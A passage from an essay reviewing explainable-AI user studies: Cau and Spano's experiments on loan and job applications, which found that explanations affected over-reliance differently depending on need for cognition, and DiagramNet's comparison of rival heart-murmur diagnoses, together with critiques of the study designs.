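The experiment would also keep the prediction, displayed confidence, medium and, as far as possible, length the same. It would need to use many sentences, randomly assign each one to all three versions, and account for some sentences being harder than others when analyzing the results. The share of wrong predictions should match the network's real error rate, or the researchers should at least tell participants how it differs.

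Even this design can't completely separate form from content, because a conversion has to add a premise, which gives the rule information that the highlighting lacks. If the researchers instead gave everyone the rule, the case and the result, nobody would have to infer anything and the forms would differ only in their order. It could help to add a group that sees the highlighted words and the rule's success rate, but not the rule. If that group did as well as the deductive group, the benefit would probably come from the success rate rather than the deduction.

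### Loan applications

A later experiment kept the layout nearly constant. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) divided 288 people into six groups, who all judged the same eight loan applications. One group worked without AI, and another saw only a prediction with its confidence and the model's overall accuracy. The other four also saw one type of explanation each: similar applications, SHAP values for each feature, a rule found by Anchors, or counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would get the opposite decision. The model, another random forest, was wrong about three of the eight applications.

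Cau and Spano found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups, although they had expected the SHAP values to produce the most accurate decisions. The model's confidence mattered more, with high confidence multiplying the odds of agreement by about 3.4 (a log-odds increase of 1.22).

In Cau and Spano's preprint, the example and counterfactual displays both listed three applications and highlighted the values that differed from the current one. The examples were real applications from the training data, whereas a program generated the counterfactuals by changing the current application.

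The two displays had similar layouts but seemed to have different effects. In follow-up analyses, Cau and Spano found that counterfactuals were associated with more agreement and less mental effort when the prediction was correct, while examples had no measurable effect. Yet people rated counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values. If these results hold up, the content of an explanation can matter even when its appearance barely changes, and people's ratings can be a poor guide to its usefulness. The results are tentative because Cau and Spano had not planned these analyses, and direct comparisons of accuracy showed no significant differences between the groups.

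Participants who saw the AI's advice agreed with its three wrong predictions between 72% and 85% of the time. These rates may overstate over-reliance, because some participants might have made the same mistakes on their own. An applicant can look reliable on paper and still turn out to be a bad risk. Measuring how much the advice misled people would require comparing these rates with the decisions of the group that worked without AI.

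### People who enjoy thinking hard

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Cau and Spano measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, with six questions, such as whether the person prefers complex problems to simple ones. They then divided participants at the median score. One might expect people who enjoy such thinking to study an explanation more closely and catch more mistakes.

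In the loan study, the trait had no significant effect on accuracy or on how difficult people found the task. Both halves ranked the application as the most important part of the display, followed by the explanation and then the information about the AI's prediction and reliability.

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined some of these data with a study of job applications, totalling 242 participants. They compared explanations based on the features of one case with rules or summaries of the model's general behaviour. When the prediction was correct, feature-based explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.5.

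When the model was wrong and had low confidence, feature-based explanations, compared with the alternatives, reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among those with a high need. Cau and Spano suggest that people who engage more deeply with the details may find reasons to accept the mistaken prediction. This resembles a known risk of abduction, in which a person thinks of one plausible cause and stops looking for others.

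The two results are compatible, since a benefit for one group and a harm for the other could cancel out in the overall average. But the reversal comes from only 133 decisions and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), which is too little evidence for designers to start choosing explanations according to a user's personality.

### Showing the competing hypotheses

A designer can show more of the abduction itself instead of converting the explanation into another form. A saliency map leaves users to think of possible causes and compare them. *Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that generates and compares possible causes for a medical diagnosis and displays the result.

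The system, called DiagramNet, diagnoses heart disease from recordings of heart sounds. Faulty heart valves cause extra sounds called murmurs, which doctors describe by their shape, meaning how the loudness changes over time. The system works in four steps:

1. It records the heart sound.
2. It proposes several diagnoses, each of which implies a murmur of a certain shape.
3. It measures how well each of these shapes fits the recording.
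4. It selects the diagnosis with the best fit.

The second step is abductive because it moves from a sound to its possible causes. In the third, we deduce what we would hear from each cause. A doctor can see how well the rejected diagnoses fitted, and so can tell whether the chosen one fitted much better or only slightly better. This meets Harman's demand that an explanation be compared with its rivals.

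According to Lim and colleagues, DiagramNet also compares the hypotheses to reach its diagnosis, whereas many explanation methods analyse a network only after it has produced an output. They found that it predicted diagnoses better than the baseline models they tested. In interviews and other qualitative tests, medical students found its murmur diagrams more clinically sound than saliency maps and preferred them.

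That preference doesn't show that the students would make better diagnoses or notice more of the system's mistakes. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of showing rival hypotheses, because the diagrams also used medical conventions that the students already knew. A direct test could give two groups the same murmur diagrams and show the rejected diagnoses to only one group.

The comparison also has the limit that van Fraassen identified in inference to the best explanation. Lim and colleagues fix the set of hypotheses in advance, so a disease outside the set can't be chosen, however well it would fit the recording. Showing a poor fit for every listed diagnosis could warn a doctor that something is missing, but the doctor would get no such warning if a wrong diagnosis happened to fit well.
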